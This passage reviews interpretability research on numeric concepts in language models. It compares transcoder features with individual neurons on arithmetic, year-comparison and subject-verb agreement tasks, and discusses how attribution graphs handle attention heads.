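Most studies of arithmetic neurons never check what the neurons do in other text. Lindsey and colleagues did check the 6 + 9 look-up feature, and found it active in several settings where the next number depends on a sum:

- in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and ends at minute 45
- in a table of costs that rise by a constant amount
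- in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995

The last case is a sum because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

This is better evidence for a general numeric concept than a high score on arithmetic prompts alone. However, it does not fully test selectivity, because Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 when the feature is active but give no percentage. They also show that the result of a look-up need not be the final answer. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer but also contribute to the features that produce 27.

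### Comparing years with features instead of neurons

We can compare features with neurons more closely on the year task in GPT-2 small, because Hanna and colleagues had already described the neurons involved. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer (589,824 in total), compared with the model's 3,072 neurons per layer. On average, 79 features are active at a time.

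The researchers built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely continuations, they took the 16 features that contributed most, then varied the start year to see what these features promote. They selected the following examples by hand:

| Feature | Start years for which it is active | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
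| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, including wrong answers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |
| 475549 | Mainly some years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

Like the neurons, some of these features promote a range of years, and the start year affects only how strongly they promote it. Feature 425104 can therefore promote 62 even when the war began in 1790.

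Goodfire judges the features somewhat less clean than Hanna and colleagues' neurons. Some respond to so few start years that they look like special cases in a look-up table, and others track properties such as parity that don't help compare years. The difference may come partly from how the researchers chose the units. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect over many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose features from one prompt about 1711 and did not intervene on them. Goodfire would probably have found other narrow features if it had used a different start year.

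The features' labels also fit less well in ordinary text. Feature 349410 seems specific to 11 in the year task, but in timestamps and technical documents it is active before many numbers below 30. Feature 399423 fires most strongly before the second half of a contrasting pair, as on "and" in "pros and cons". The researchers interpret it as a general feature for opposites, with odd and even as one case. It could also be polysemantic, and they report no experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

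### Neurons as a basis for circuits

Ameisen and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, their features scored higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability and gave better attribution graphs. But the researchers set every neuron below a chosen threshold to zero, which discards information the model may use.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that such comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. It also points out that earlier work often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the baseline rather than the neurons, which are the activations before the layer's output matrix. Its main test is a subject–verb agreement benchmark. For example, given "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B has to rank "have" above "has". The benchmark has four kinds of sentence, and the researchers used 300 pairs of each kind to find a circuit and 40 others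 to test it.

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the rest with their averages. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when all units have their average values. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit by 3.8 and the fully averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

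Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, a common way to estimate effects, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The gap closed when the researchers instead used RelP, which replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

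This result concerns singular and plural, so it is weak evidence about how the model represents a number like 37. The neurons in a small circuit also needn't be clean. Neuron 11158 in layer 30, one of the most important in the agreement circuit, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The benchmark shows that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with features, but it doesn't measure how selective the neurons are.

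The paper's arithmetic experiment is more directly relevant to numeric concepts. The neurons for the ten possible last digits of a sum come from this experiment, which used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, neuron 11237 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B contributes an estimated 3.67% to the answer on average when the sum ends in 2, and 0.00% otherwise.

Not all these neurons are specific to one digit. Neuron 3964 in layer 20 ranks sums ending in 7 above other sums about 92% of the time, and does the same for sums ending in 6 about 91% of the time. Neurons for the tens digit are noisier, and the researchers suggest they may track the approximate sum instead.

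To check for chance matches, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one clear neuron for 2 and one for 5, both factors of 10. For 3, 7 and 9, scores stayed close to chance. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance matches that turned up because many neurons were searched. However, the scores measure when a neuron contributes to the answer, and a neuron could also fire on sums where it has little effect.

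Claude's features and Llama's neurons correspond to similar numeric concepts, but they come from different models. None of these studies scored features and neurons in the same model for the same numeric concept, on both arithmetic and ordinary text. That comparison would show more directly whether features or neurons are cleaner.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Attribution graphs bias comparisons between MLP layers and attention heads, because they tend to show numeric structure in the MLP layers even when a head does part of the computation. The transcoder replaces only the MLP layers, so MLP features become the labelled points in the graph, while attention heads appear only within the connections between those points. If a successor head turned 37 into 38, the graph could show a feature for 37 connected to the output "38", with no separate component for the head that added one.

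The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

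Their interventions can't fill this gap because they keep the attention patterns from the original run. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when it estimates each neuron's effect, but the neuron study tests its final circuits in the original model.

The bias is probably small for addition. Stolfo and colleagues, and later Mamidanna and colleagues, intervened on both attention and MLP layers, and their results also suggest that heads mainly move the numbers while MLP layers compute the sum. A graph of MLP features could be much more misleading for succession, where heads do the incrementing.

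Ameisen and colleagues propose two ways to include attention. The first is to trace each attention score back to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so this method quickly becomes unwieldy. The second is to train replacements for attention layers, as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* takes the second approach, and its units for ranges and last digits represent the same kinds of concept as the transcoder features in Claude.
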